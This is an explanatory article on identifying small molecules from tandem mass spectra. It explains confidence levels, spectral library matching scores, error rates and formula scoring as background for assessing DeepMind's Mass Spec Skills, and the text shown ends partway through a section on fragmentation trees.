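# Mass Spec Skills compared with established software for identifying compounds from mass spectra

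## What a tandem mass spectrum records and what counts as identifying a compound

Mass Spec Skills is a set of instructions and software tools for identifying small molecules from mass spectrometry data. Google DeepMind released it on 25 November 2026 for Antigravity, a platform where a language model works as an agent, calling tools in a loop and choosing each next step based on the results. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing the company's Gemini models with "established mass spectrometry tools". This raises the question of how much Gemini adds to what the tools already achieved without it.

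The answer depends on what the instrument measures, and on what chemists will accept as an identification.

### From sample to spectrum

A mass spectrometer can only weigh charged molecules, and it works poorly when thousands of kinds arrive together, so laboratories separate the sample first. In liquid chromatography, a pump drives the dissolved sample through a narrow column packed with coated particles. The more strongly a compound clings to the coating, the later it comes out, and the time it takes is its retention time. For one set of 514 human brain samples in Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues (2023), *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics*, the solvent went from 5% to 100% acetonitrile over seven minutes, which washes water-loving compounds out first and fatty ones last. The choice of column strongly affects which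 compounds are found. *Functional metabolomics of the human scalp* compared two types of column. The one suited to polar compounds produced 286 matches to known spectra and the other produced 105, with only 78 in common.

As the liquid leaves the column, a high voltage turns it into a mist of charged droplets, which dry out and leave charged molecules behind. This is called electrospray ionisation. Most often a molecule picks up a proton, forming an ion written as [M+H]+, but it can also pick up sodium, potassium or ammonium. Each of these charged forms is an adduct, and a single compound commonly appears as several. Deleray, Charron-Lamoureux and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules*, measured 436 related compounds. They obtained 416 spectra of the protonated form, 147 of the sodium form, 53 with ammonium,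 25 with potassium, and 122 of molecules that had lost water before the instrument selected them. Some compounds barely ionise. Bittremieux and colleagues point out that molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen are very rare in electrospray data.

The spectrometer then records the mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) of every ion arriving at that moment and isolates one, called the precursor, for closer study. In the brain samples, the instrument took the five most abundant ions, fragmented each once, and then skipped those ions for 30 seconds to leave time for weaker ones. Many weak ions are still never selected. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* gives a typical coverage of 30–60%, so much of what the instrument detects has no fragment data.

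In the last step, fragmentation, the instrument accelerates the precursor ions into a chamber of gas, often helium or nitrogen. *Propagating annotations of molecular networks using in silico fragmentation* describes the effect as heating, in which collisions build up energy in the ion until some of its bonds break. Many copies of the same molecule go through this at once, and they don't all break in the same place. The tandem mass spectrum, or MS/MS spectrum, is the resulting list of fragment m/z values with an intensity for each. Only charged pieces reach the detector, so a neutral piece shows up only as a gap between two peaks.

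*FraGNNet* (2024), a paper on predicting spectra by computer, explains that higher collision energy generally breaks the molecule up further. The same compound can therefore give noticeably different spectra on two instruments, or on one instrument at two settings, which complicates any method that compares a new spectrum with an old one.

### Caffeine as a worked example

Caffeine, C8H10N4O2, has a mass of 194.0804 daltons if every atom is the most common isotope of its element. (A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom.) A proton adds 1.0073, so protonated caffeine appears at m/z 195.0877. In the collision chamber it loses methyl isocyanate (CH3NCO, 57.0215), leaving a fragment at 138.0662. That fragment then loses carbon monoxide (27.9949), leaving one at 110.0713.

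| m/z | Formula of the ion | Piece lost to reach it | Error of 5 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195.0877 | C8H11N4O2+ | none (precursor) | ±0.0010 |
| 138.0662 | C6H8N3O+ | CH3NCO, 57.0215 | ±0.0007 |
| 110.0713 | C5H8N3+ | CO, 27.9949 | ±0.0006 |

The chemist starts from the left-hand column and has to work out the rest. How much they can work out depends on the instrument's error, which chemists give in parts per million (ppm). An error of 5 ppm at m/z 195.0877 is 195.0877 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or just under 0.001, so the true value lies between about 195.0867 and 195.0887.

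An accurate mass measurement can rule out many compounds, including some with nearly the same mass. Protonated 9-aminoacridine, a dye with the formula C13H10N2, appears at m/z 195.0917, which is 0.0040 higher than protonated caffeine. The gap is about 21 ppm, so an instrument accurate to 5 ppm can tell the two apart. At 25 ppm, the tolerance that Bittremieux and colleagues allowed for time-of-flight instruments when they computed formulas, both would remain possible.

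Accurate masses also help identify fragments. A loss of 28 could be carbon monoxide (27.9949), nitrogen gas (28.0061) or ethylene (28.0313). The two closest differ by 0.0112, and the combined 5 ppm errors of the peaks at 138 and 110 are about 0.0013 at worst, so here the loss has to be carbon monoxide. The margin shrinks in larger molecules, because 5 ppm of a larger mass is a wider window and more combinations of atoms fall inside it. Different fragments of one molecule can also have nearly the same m/z, which *FraGNNet* lists as one complication of the analysis.

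Assigning the wrong adduct harms identification more than a small mass error does. Caffeine with sodium in place of the proton appears at m/z 217.0696. If software treats this ion as a protonated molecule, it will subtract 1.0073 and get a neutral mass of 216.0623. It will then search for formulas about 22 daltons too heavy, which rules out caffeine however accurate the instrument is.

### Formula, connectivity and stereochemistry

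Identifying a molecule can mean three things, each more specific than the last. The formula gives the number of atoms of each element. Connectivity adds which atoms bond to which. Stereochemistry adds how the atoms are arranged in space, for instance whether the molecule is the left-handed or right-handed version of a mirror-image pair.

Knowing a compound's formula still leaves many possible ways its atoms could be connected. *JESTR*, a paper on ranking candidate structures, counts 44,374 known structures in the public database PubChem with the formula C12H18N2O2. Molecules with the same formula are isomers, and even a perfect measurement of exact mass cannot distinguish them.

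Fragments can sometimes distinguish compounds that have the same formula. Theobromine (from cocoa), theophylline (an asthma drug) and paraxanthine (the main product of caffeine breakdown in the body) are all C7H8N4O2, and all appear at m/z 181.0720 when protonated. Each is caffeine with one methyl group missing from a different position. Theophylline and paraxanthine still have a methyl group on the nitrogen that breaks away, so they lose CH3NCO, as caffeine does, and leave a fragment at m/z 124.0505. Theobromine has a hydrogen there instead, so it loses HNCO (43.0058) and leaves a fragment at m/z 138.0662. This difference distinguishes theobromine from the other two, but theophylline and paraxanthine can't be told apart by this loss.

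Software usually represents such structures as SMILES, a line of text with letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and matching digits where a ring closes. Caffeine, for example, is `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`. One molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, depending on which atom comes first, so comparing strings is an awkward way to check whether two answers agree.

Chemists use the InChIKey for that purpose, a fixed-length code that a program computes from the structure. Caffeine's is `RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N`. The first block, of fourteen letters, depends only on the formula and which atoms are bonded to each other. Stereochemistry affects only the second block. For example, the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine have the same first block but different second blocks. The left-handed form is `QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ-REOHCLBHSA-N` and the right-handed form is `QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ-UWTATZPHSA-N`.

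Tests of identification software often compare only the first block of the InChIKey, so an answer with the right bonds but the wrong handedness counts as correct. This is fair because MS/MS spectra generally carry little information about stereochemistry, but it means that "correct structure" in an accuracy figure usually refers only to connectivity.

### Levels of confidence

Chemists distinguish an annotation, which is a proposed structure, from an identification, which is a structure confirmed by measuring a reference standard (a pure sample of the known compound) under the same conditions. They usually report the strength of the evidence on a five-level scale by Emma Schymanski and colleagues, which runs from 5 for a bare mass to 1 for a confirmed structure. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, a review of the chemicals that pass from packaging into food, calls this scale the most widely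 adopted framework.

| Level | What the chemist can state | Evidence | The caffeine signal at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass | An accurate m/z | Something at 195.0877 |
| 4 | A formula | Mass, isotope pattern and fragments fit one formula | C8H10N4O2 |
| 3 | A tentative structure | Fragments fit a structure, but others remain possible | A purine with three methyl groups, positions open |
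| 2b | A probable structure | Diagnostic fragments or chemical context leave one structure; no library spectrum exists | Caffeine, argued from its fragments |
| 2a | A probable structure | The spectrum matches one in a reference library | Caffeine, by comparison with another laboratory's spectrum |
| 1 | A confirmed structure | Mass, MS/MS spectrum and retention time all match a reference standard | Pure caffeine, run on the same instrument, behaves identically |

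An older scale, published by the Metabolomics Standards Initiative in 2007, runs from 1 (confirmed with a standard) through 2 (a specific proposed structure) and 3 (a family of compounds) to 4 (unknown). The meaning of "Level 3" therefore depends on which scale a paper uses. Neither scale has a separate level for handedness, but *Metabolomics on Apple (Malus domestica) Cuticle* uses a version that adds a Level 0 for full stereochemistry.

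If a laboratory has no pure sample of a compound, a spectrum that matches a library spectrum peak for peak reaches at most Level 2a on Schymanski's scale, however high the match score. Laboratories differ on how good the match has to be. *Comprehensive HRMS Chemical Characterization of Pomegranate-Based Antioxidant Drinks* requires a similarity score above 0.7. *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data* requires an unambiguous match with no conflicting candidates, and assigns Level 3 when the position of a group on the molecule can't be determined.

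The stricter rule seems better, because a high-scoring match can be consistent with many molecules. *The critical role that spectral libraries play* (Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein) gives the example of a library match to hexenoylcarnitine, a compound that carries fatty acids in the body. Hexenoylcarnitine has 14 possible isomers, which differ in the position of the double bond and the arrangement of the molecule in space, and routine matching cannot distinguish them. The paper therefore grades the match as Level 3 on the older scale. Reaching Level 1 would require running all the possible isomers under the same conditions to see which one leaves the column at the same time as the unknown, or using another technique such as nuclear magnetic resonance.

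Far fewer compounds can be confirmed than matched. Deleray and colleagues' new library produced 161,626 matches in public data, covering 334 compounds. They treated each match as a hypothesis and, in selected samples, compared retention time and speed of travel through a gas with those of their own synthetic standards. This confirmed nine previously unreported compounds in human material. They also warn that some of the 17,893 matches to their shortest chain may come from an isomer built on lactate.

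Often nobody sells or has made the standard. For many of the unintended substances in food packaging, Level 2 is the most confident identification possible, according to *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*. Its example is a group of by-products in biodegradable adhesives, which chemists assigned from exact mass, consistent fragments and knowledge of the two starting materials.

A correct formula can fit several structures. Suppose a signal at m/z 181.0720 is known to have the formula C7H8N4O2, and the five candidates are theobromine, theophylline, paraxanthine and two rarer molecules with the methyl groups in other positions. The formula alone supports only Level 4. A strong fragment at m/z 124.0505 counts against theobromine and favours the candidates with a methyl group on the nitrogen that is lost, which raises the identification to Level 3. It stays at Level 3 as long as more than one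 candidate fits.

A program may still rank theophylline first and be right, but the level stays the same because it depends on the evidence for an answer, not on whether the answer is true. In benchmarks for identification software, the tester knows the compound in advance and marks only whether the first-ranked structure is correct. A program could therefore score very highly on a benchmark with answers that a chemist would have to report as Level 2 or Level 3 if the same spectra came from an unknown sample.

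Published studies differ in what they count as identifying a compound. *NAPRT-mediated deamidated NAD biosynthesis enhances colon tissue resiliency and suppresses tumorigenesis*, a study of colon tissue, uses "identified" only for compounds whose mass and retention time match the laboratory's own measurements on the same platform. *Evaluation of MassFrontier, MetFrag, MS-FINDER, and SIRIUS for Metabolite Annotation* re-examined 28 signals that had separated patients with depressive disorders from healthy people and had been named on weaker evidence. Four had been named from a spectral library, two with scores above 87 and two with scores of 55–60. The rest had been named by a database search on exact mass alone, which on Schymanski's scale supports a formula at most.

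### How few spectra receive an annotation

DeepMind says libraries can annotate about 5% of measured spectra on average and 10% of those from human samples, according to IT之家's *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. The figures probably come from the 2023 paper by Bittremieux and colleagues, which gives both in its opening sentence.

That paper also reports its own count of library matches. It covers 521 million MS/MS spectra from 1,335 public datasets, with samples ranging from soil and food to marine animals and people. The reference library was that of GNPS, a public platform for sharing such data, which then held 221,224 spectra. On average, 5.5% of the spectra in a dataset matched the library, and the median was 3.6%. A contaminant recorded a thousand times counts a thousand times, but this repetition has little effect on the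 rate. When Bittremieux and colleagues merged near-identical spectra into 8.5 million groups, they could annotate 454,091 of the groups, or 5.3%. All of these annotations are Level 2 or 3 library matches, and a match alone does not make any of them an identification.

The 10% for human data is harder to trace to a count. Bittremieux and colleagues take it from the earlier review by Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, which also reports that the average across all public GNPS data rose from 2% in 2014 to 13% in 2022. Over the same years, the public library grew from 23,790 to 586,647 spectra.

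More recent figures also vary. Deleray and colleagues reported in September 2026 that 142,538,419 of more than 1.7 billion public spectra had a match, or 8.1%, whereas a January preprint of the same paper gave roughly 14%. The match rate depends on the library, the data included and the score at which a match counts, so a single percentage is only a rough estimate. DeepMind's 5% is at the low end of the published range.

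Other published percentages measure different things. The human scalp study counted features, meaning signals with a particular m/z and retention time, and annotated 2–4% of them, compared with the 10% for human samples. The share rose to 9–10% when the search also accepted related molecules with shifted masses. *Chemists Are on the Hunt for the Other 99 Percent* (2023), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, says that scientists know the structures of "maybe 1 percent" of compounds. That is a guess about billions of possible chemicals, most of which no instrument has recorded.

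The unannotated remainder is nicknamed "dark matter", which *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome* defines as the features or MS/MS spectra in a dataset that the instrument detected but nobody could annotate. One compound produces several signals, and Chi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systematic pre-annotation explains the “dark matter” in LC-MS metabolomics* that there are far fewer compounds than features, so dark matter is not a count of undiscovered molecules. Some of these spectra come from familiar compounds in an ionic form that no library includes, such as an unusual adduct or two molecules stuck together. Many come from molecules that are already in a public structure database, IT之家 reports, but whose spectra are not yet in any reference library.

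## Matching a spectrum against libraries of measured spectra

The oldest way to annotate a spectrum is to look for a known compound with a similar spectrum. *PyCompound*, which introduces an open-source package for doing this, describes library matching as still one of the most routinely used methods. The program first discards every library spectrum whose precursor m/z doesn't match the unknown's. It then pairs the unknown's fragment peaks with those of each remaining spectrum, computes a similarity score between 0 and 1, and reports the compounds that score above a threshold.

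The precursor filter greatly reduces the number of spectra to score. With a tolerance of 10 ppm, a search for protonated caffeine keeps only precursors within about 0.002 of m/z 195.0877. That removes the slightly heavier 9-aminoacridine but keeps every isomer of caffeine. Li, Kind and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral entropy outperforms MS/MS dot product similarity for small-molecule compound identification*, searched 434,287 library spectra against each other with this tolerance. The filter left about 25.6 million pairs to score, instead of the tens of billions in a full comparison.

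The program pairs peaks whose m/z values differ by no more than a small tolerance, 0.05 in that study, and uses each peak only once. Li and colleagues also dropped peaks less than 1% as tall as the tallest one, because many of those are noise.

### Cosine similarity

The most common score treats each spectrum as a list of numbers, one for each m/z, and measures the angle between the two lists. If a and b are the peak heights of the two spectra, then

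cosine = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

The sum in the numerator includes only paired peaks, since an unpaired peak is multiplied by zero. The sums in the denominator include all the peaks, so every unpaired peak lowers the score. Identical spectra score 1, and spectra with no peaks in common score 0.

Programs often take the square root of each intensity first, so that the tallest peak counts for less. Suppose an unknown has three peaks and the library spectrum of caffeine also has three, with intensities chosen here to keep the arithmetic easy:

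| m/z | Unknown: intensity | Square root | Library: intensity | Square root | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138.0662 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 110.0713 | 25 | 5 | 49 | 7 | 35 |
| 97.0284 | 4 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 83.0604 | none | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The products add up to 135. Squaring the roots gives back the intensities, which add up to 129 for the unknown and 158 for the library spectrum. The cosine is therefore 135 ÷ (√129 × √158) = 135 ÷ 142.8, or 0.95. With the raw intensities instead of their square roots, it would be 0.97, because the shared peak at 138 would outweigh the other peaks.

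Other versions also multiply each peak by its m/z, because heavier fragments tend to be more characteristic of a molecule (Wei, Belanger and colleagues, 2019, *Rapid Prediction of Electron−Ionization Mass Spectrometry Using Neural Networks*). Two programs can therefore give different "cosine" scores for the same pair of spectra, so a threshold that works in one may be wrong for the other.

### Entropy similarity

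Li and colleagues proposed a score based on entropy, a measure from information theory of how widely a total is spread out. They scale the intensities I of a spectrum to add up to 1 and compute

S = −Σ(I × ln I)

A spectrum with a single peak has an entropy of 0, and one with n equally tall peaks has an entropy of ln n. To compare spectra A and B, the program mixes them in equal parts and computes the entropy of the mixture, S_AB. Mixing two identical spectra changes nothing, whereas mixing different ones spreads the intensity over more peaks. The score is

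similarity = 1 − (2 × S_AB − S_A − S_B) ÷ ln 4

If the spectra have no peaks in common, the part in brackets equals ln 4 and the score is 0. For the caffeine example, S_A is 0.623, S_B is 0.816 and S_AB is 0.760, so the score is 0.94, close to the cosine score.

Li and colleagues recommend a version that also weights the intensities. If a spectrum's entropy, S, is below 3, the program raises each intensity to the power 0.25 + 0.25 × S and rescales before comparing. This makes the small peaks larger, most of all in spectra with few peaks. The small peaks are important because related molecules often share their tallest peak. ADP and ATP, for example, both have their tallest peak at m/z 136.062, from the adenine they share, and can be told apart only by their weaker peaks. The weighting lowers the score in the caffeine example to 0.84 because the two small unpaired peaks now count for more.

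Li and colleagues tested 43 similarity measures on NIST20, the 2020 edition of a commercial library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They removed each test spectrum from the library, so the right answer was always another spectrum of the same compound, measured on a different instrument or at a different collision energy. Weighted entropy performed best, with an area under the curve of 0.958, which is roughly the chance that a correct pair scores higher than an incorrect one. Ordinary cosine did worse than 27 other measures, and a single intense noise peak lowered its scores drastically.

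### Modified cosine and molecular networks

An ordinary search cannot find relatives of a known compound, because the precursor filter excludes anything with a different mass. Removing the filter helps only partly, since the fragments may have shifted too. Caffeine and two of its relatives show both possibilities:

| Compound | Precursor | First main fragment | After losing CO |
|---|---|---|---|
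| Caffeine | 195.0877 | 138.0662 | 110.0713 |
| Theobromine | 181.0720 | 138.0662 | 110.0713 |
| Theophylline | 181.0720 | 124.0505 | 96.0556 |

Theobromine has the same fragments as caffeine because caffeine's extra methyl group is on the piece that breaks away. Theophylline's fragments are each 14.0157 lighter than caffeine's, as is its precursor, so ordinary cosine finds no matching fragments.

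*Spec2Vec* defines modified cosine as letting a peak match another at the same m/z or at an m/z shifted by the difference between the precursors, with each peak used only once. The rest of the calculation is the same. *SIMILE enables alignment of tandem mass spectra with statistical significance* gives a larger example with two bile acids, one of which has an extra hydroxyl group and another hydroxyl in a different place. Modified cosine paired 7 of their 18 or 19 peaks, including the two tallest, and gave a score of 0.84.

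The method works best when all the added or missing mass is in one place. If a molecule differs from its relative at two distant positions, some fragments carry only one of the changes. Those fragments shift by only part of the total mass difference, and neither rule pairs them.

A program can also compare neutral losses, which it calculates by subtracting each fragment's m/z from the precursor's. *CFM-ID 4.0* offers this as a neutral-loss search. Caffeine and theophylline both lose 57.0215 and then 27.9949, so their loss spectra match. Theobromine first loses 43.0058, so this search would miss it, although ordinary fragment matching would find it.

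Molecular networking applies modified cosine to a whole dataset. GNPS computes the score between the spectra in a sample and draws the result as a graph. *Advances in decomposing complex metabolite mixtures using substructure- and network-based computational metabolomics* dates the method to 2012 and describes a graph in which each node is an MS/MS spectrum and a line joins two nodes if their similarity exceeds a user-set threshold. If one node matches caffeine in a library and its neighbour is 14.0157 Da lighter, the neighbour is probably caffeine with a methyl group missing. The chemist still has to work out which methyl group is missing, so the annotation is usually no better than Level 3.

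### Learned similarity measures

Two molecules can have similar structures even when few of their fragments match. In *MS2DeepScore*, Huber, van der Burg and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a neural network to predict structural similarity from a pair of spectra. The network sorts each spectrum's peaks into bins by m/z and converts them to a vector of 200 numbers. The predicted similarity is the cosine between the two vectors.

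The target is Tanimoto similarity, which compares two molecular fingerprints, which list the substructures in each molecule. It is the number of substructures found in both molecules divided by the number found in at least one. If 40 substructures are found in at least one molecule and 30 of them are in both, the similarity is 0.75.

*An evaluation methodology for machine learning-based tandem mass spectra similarity prediction* reports a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.17 for a retrained MS2DeepScore, and 0.26 for pairs of molecules with a true similarity above 0.6. These pairs matter most for naming a compound, so MS2DeepScore looks better suited to finding related compounds than to choosing between close candidates. MS2DeepScore 2.0 can also compare spectra of positive ions with spectra of negative ones, which often share hardly any fragments. According to *Cross ionization mode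 chemical similarity prediction between tandem mass spectra in metabolomics*, this mainly helps chemists organise a dataset by joining groups of related spectra that would otherwise stay separate.

MS2DeepScore learns from spectra of known compounds, which are scarce. In *Self-supervised learning of molecular representations from millions of tandem mass spectra*, Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues (2025) trained their model, DreaMS, mostly on spectra that nobody has annotated. They hid 30% of the m/z values in each spectrum and had the network predict which of 20,000 bins each hidden value fell in. They also gave it two spectra from the same run and had it predict which compound left the chromatography column first. The network has 116 million parameters and turns each spectrum into 1,024 numbers.

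In The Analytical Scientist's *Living the DreaMS* (2025), two of the developers recall that the model learned nothing useful about structure when they trained it on about 700 million public spectra. Training worked after they filtered out noise and near-duplicates, which left about 24 million spectra.

Even then, the model often missed small differences between molecules. Bushuiev and colleagues corrected this with a short second round of training on only about 25,000 spectra of 5,500 molecules. They grouped the spectra in threes, with two from the same compound and one from a different compound of almost the same mass. They then tested DreaMS on about 750,000 pairs of NIST20 spectra, excluding every molecule in the training library. The incorrect pairs had precursors within 10 ppm of each other, so mass alone could not distinguish them from correct pairs. DreaMS substantially outperformed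 44 established measures, including spectral entropy.

That is good evidence that a learned score can rank library spectra better than a formula can, but formulas are easier to check. A chemist can see which peaks produced a high cosine, an advantage that *Weighting Low-Intensity MS/MS Ions and m/z Frequency for Spectral Library Annotation* points out, but can learn little from looking at 1,024 numbers.

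DreaMS can also process a million spectra in about an hour on one data-centre graphics card or seven hours on a laptop. Bushuiev and colleagues used it to build a network of 201 million public spectra, grouped into 34 million nodes. From a random node, the nearest library spectrum was typically six steps away. One chain of neighbours linked a spectrum from a psoriasis study to azoxystrobin, a fungicide. This link is a hypothesis about which compound produced the spectrum, and it does not show that the fungicide has anything to do with the disease.

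### The libraries and what they cover

All of these scores depend on what the library contains. NIST's library is among the largest. Its 2026 edition, NIST26, holds 3.2 million spectra of 68,635 compounds, according to NIST's *Tandem Mass Spectral Library*. The spectra come from 567,114 different precursor ions, which averages to about eight ions per compound and between five and six spectra per ion.

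NIST released this edition on 9 June 2026, adding 17,000 compounds, among them nitazenes (a class of potent opioids) and more of the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS. The package also includes a separate library of spectra for more than 382,000 compounds, measured by electron ionisation, a method for substances that vaporise easily. Chemists don't use that library to match electrospray MS/MS spectra.

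| Library | Contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| NIST26 | 3.2 million spectra of 68,635 compounds (2026) | Sold by instrument makers and distributors; preinstalled on many instruments |
| MassBank | Spectra contributed by research groups | Open |
| MassBank of North America (MoNA) | Public spectra gathered from around the world; 142,903 experimental ones in Li and colleagues' 2021 download | Free to download |
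| GNPS | Community spectra, strong in natural products; 586,647 in the public library in 2022 | Free to download |
| mzCloud | Curated spectra, many at several collision energies | Searched online or through Thermo Fisher's software |

DeepMind used the MoNA collection to test Mass Spec Skills. Open and commercial libraries differ in quality as well as cost. NIST checks the spectra in its commercial library extensively by hand. Li and colleagues note that the open libraries MoNA and GNPS include more natural products but may also contain many noisy or impure spectra. They found an unusually large number of GNPS spectra with an entropy above 5, and this excess largely disappeared when they removed peaks below 1% of the tallest. But anyone can download and redistribute much of the open data, whereas the licence prevented Bushuiev and colleagues from publishing the NIST20 spectra they had used.

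A library covers fewer molecules than it has spectra. After filtering, Bushuiev and colleagues had about 483,000 spectra of only about 28,000 molecules from MoNA and NIST20 combined. Typical libraries hold between 10,000 and 100,000 structures, while PubChem lists roughly 100 million compounds. Even if all of NIST26's compounds were in PubChem, the library would cover only about one PubChem compound in 1,500. If NIST added 17,000 compounds every three years, it would need more than 17,000 years to measure the rest.

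Which compounds a library lacks matters more than how many, because much of PubChem will never turn up in a blood or soil sample. Simone Zuffa, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Loi (2024), in *MASST 2.0*, that libraries mostly contain common metabolites and molecules that are easy to make or buy. That leaves out thousands or perhaps millions of molecules that only particular microbes produce. A laboratory studying drugs in urine will therefore find far more matches than one studying soil bacteria, even if both use the same software and library.

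### How often a match is wrong

Laboratories commonly accept matches that score above 0.7 or 0.8. The usual measure of such a cutoff's reliability is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted matches that are wrong. If a search accepts 200 matches and 20 are wrong, the rate is 10%.

Li and colleagues knew the compounds, so they could count the errors directly. In NIST20, about 15% of matches were wrong even at an entropy similarity of 0.9, for spectra with an entropy above 1. For spectra with lower entropy, the rate was over 23%. The test was demanding because NIST20 contains many closely related compounds and the search could not match a spectrum to itself.

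They also matched 37,299 spectra of natural products from their own collection against NIST20, which is closer to ordinary use. At a threshold of 0.75, fewer than 10% of the entropy matches were wrong. The error rate for ordinary cosine barely fell to 15%, even with a threshold above 0.95. In data from the human gut, where they had annotated 770 compounds by retention time, MS/MS spectrum and manual checking, the entropy search produced 26 wrong annotations at 0.75 (5.8%), compared with 50 for cosine (9.6%). The entropy search ignored the precursor peak and the cosine search did not, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

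When the compounds in a sample are unknown, the share of wrong matches can't be counted directly. One way to estimate it, borrowed from protein research, is to add decoys, which are fake spectra that are never the correct match. Suppose the software searches a library together with an equal number of decoys, and 1,000 matches to real spectra and 50 matches to decoys score above the threshold. If wrong matches fall on real and fake spectra equally often, about 50 of the 1,000 matches to real spectra are also wrong, a false discovery rate of 5%.

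Good decoys are hard to make for small molecules. A program can make a decoy for a protein fragment by shuffling its sequence of amino acids, but a small molecule has no sequence. *DIAMetAlyzer allows automated false-discovery rate-controlled analysis for data-independent acquisition in metabolomics* builds decoys from a fragmentation tree, a diagram of which fragment formed from which. The program makes a different fragment the root of the tree and recalculates the rest. The resulting spectrum has realistic losses but belongs to no real compound. Li and colleagues object that nobody has measured such spectra, so they may not resemble those of real molecules. In that case, the decoys would get too few matches, and the estimated error rate would be too low.

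In *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching*, Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues (2017) estimated error rates for 70 public datasets, both with decoys and with a statistical model of the scores. They found that the settings had to be adjusted for each project, and that this increased the number of annotations on average. A fixed cut-off such as 0.7 is therefore a poor guide to reliability unless someone has checked it on similar data.

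### Where library search fails

A search can miss the correct compound if the library spectrum was measured at a different collision energy. Suppose a library's only caffeine spectrum was measured at low energy, with intensities of 100 at m/z 138 and 4 at m/z 110. A laboratory measures caffeine at high energy and gets 16 at m/z 138, 100 at m/z 110 and 64 at m/z 83. After taking the square root of each intensity, the cosine similarity is 60 ÷ (√104 × √180), or 0.44, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the correct match. This is why NIST measures each ion several times, and why Li and colleagues advise laboratories to record unknowns at more than one energy. A difference in instrument type seems less harmful, since Li and colleagues still got acceptable results when they searched spectra from one common type of instrument against a library from another.

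By contrast, too many compounds fit a spectrum with three peaks. The unknown in the worked example has an entropy of 0.62, which puts it in the group where more than 23% of matches were wrong at a score of 0.9. If the spectra have only one peak, all isomers that mainly lose water will match each other perfectly. Complex molecules can also produce simple spectra. Guanosine, one of the building blocks of RNA, produces only one abundant fragment, while the smaller amino acid valine produces several.

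A search can return the wrong isomer even when the spectra are rich and clean. In the NIST20 test, the error rate rose again above a score of 0.95 because some isomers have almost identical spectra. About 30% of the wrong matches above 0.75 differed from the true molecule by a single bond, such as the one joining a methoxy group (an oxygen with a methyl group attached) to a ring. When Li and colleagues counted these near misses as correct, the error rate at 0.9 fell below 10% for spectra with an entropy between 1 and 3. A near miss is useful for many purposes, provided the laboratory reports it as one. Li and colleagues recommend considering all the molecules with similar scores and using retention time or another independent measurement to choose between them.

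Better scoring cannot identify a compound that is absent from the library. At best, the search returns nothing, as it did for the 56% of natural-product spectra that had no NIST20 entry within 10 ppm. The other 16,059 spectra had candidates of the right mass, but for 24.5% of them the library contained neither the true compound nor an isomer within one bond of it. Any match for those spectra had to be wrong, and a user could not tell this from the score alone.

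A chemist can still learn where such a compound has been found without naming it. MASST, a search engine from the group behind GNPS, looks for the same spectrum in public datasets, and a version called microbeMASST covers more than 60,000 samples of microbes grown in isolation. A match there shows which organisms make the molecule, but not its structure. To find the structure, the chemist can next search a database such as PubChem.

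## Working out the formula and ranking structures from a database

A structure database such as PubChem can supply candidates for compounds that no spectral library covers. In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026) suggest resolving most spectra by library matching and database search, and saving more resource-intensive methods for the few that matter most.

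Software usually works out the molecular formula first, because that rules out most of the structures in the database. It then ranks the remaining structures by how well each accounts for the fragments.

### Enumerating and scoring formulas

The program lists every combination of atoms whose total mass is within the instrument's error of the measured mass. It normally allows carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur, and adds chlorine or other elements if the data indicate them. It drops combinations that cannot form a molecule, such as those with more hydrogen than the other atoms can bond to.

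The first three formulas below match caffeine's neutral mass of 194.0804 to within 5 ppm, and the fourth matches to within 10 ppm.

| Formula | Error (ppm) | Peak one unit heavier | Peak two units heavier | Explains the fragments at 138.0662 and 110.0713? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8H10N4O2 (caffeine) | 0 | 10.3% | 0.9% | Both |
| C8H18OS2 | −2.4 | 10.5% | 9.6% | Neither |
| CH10N10S | +3.5 | 5.6% | 4.6% | Neither |
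| C7H14O6 | −6.9 | 8.0% | 1.5% | Neither |

The two middle columns describe the isotope pattern. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, so in the scan before fragmentation each compound appears as a main peak followed by smaller peaks at higher masses. The percentages are the heights of those peaks relative to the main one. Over 4% of sulfur atoms are two units heavier than the rest, so a compound with two sulfur atoms has a conspicuous peak two units above the main one, which caffeine lacks. C7H14O6, the formula of the plant sugar alcohol pinitol, is harder to exclude this way because the instrument would have to distinguish a peak of 8% from one of 10%.

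SIRIUS, a program from Sebastian Böcker's group in Jena, turns this comparison into a probability. *Molecular Formula Identification with SIRIUS* (Dührkop, Scheubert and Böcker, 2013) describes how the program computes the ideal isotope pattern for each formula and then calculates how likely the measured deviations would be. SIRIUS assumes that errors in mass and in the logarithm of relative height each follow a normal distribution, and it allows weak peaks to deviate more than strong ones. The score is the sum of the log probabilities.

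### Fragmentation trees

A fragment can't contain an atom that the whole molecule lacks. The tallest peak in caffeine's spectrum, at m/z 138.0662, is a fragment with the formula C6H8N3O+. Pinitol (C7H14O6) has no nitrogen, and no combination of its atoms comes within 5 ppm of that mass, so the peak would have to be noise if pinitol's formula were the right one.

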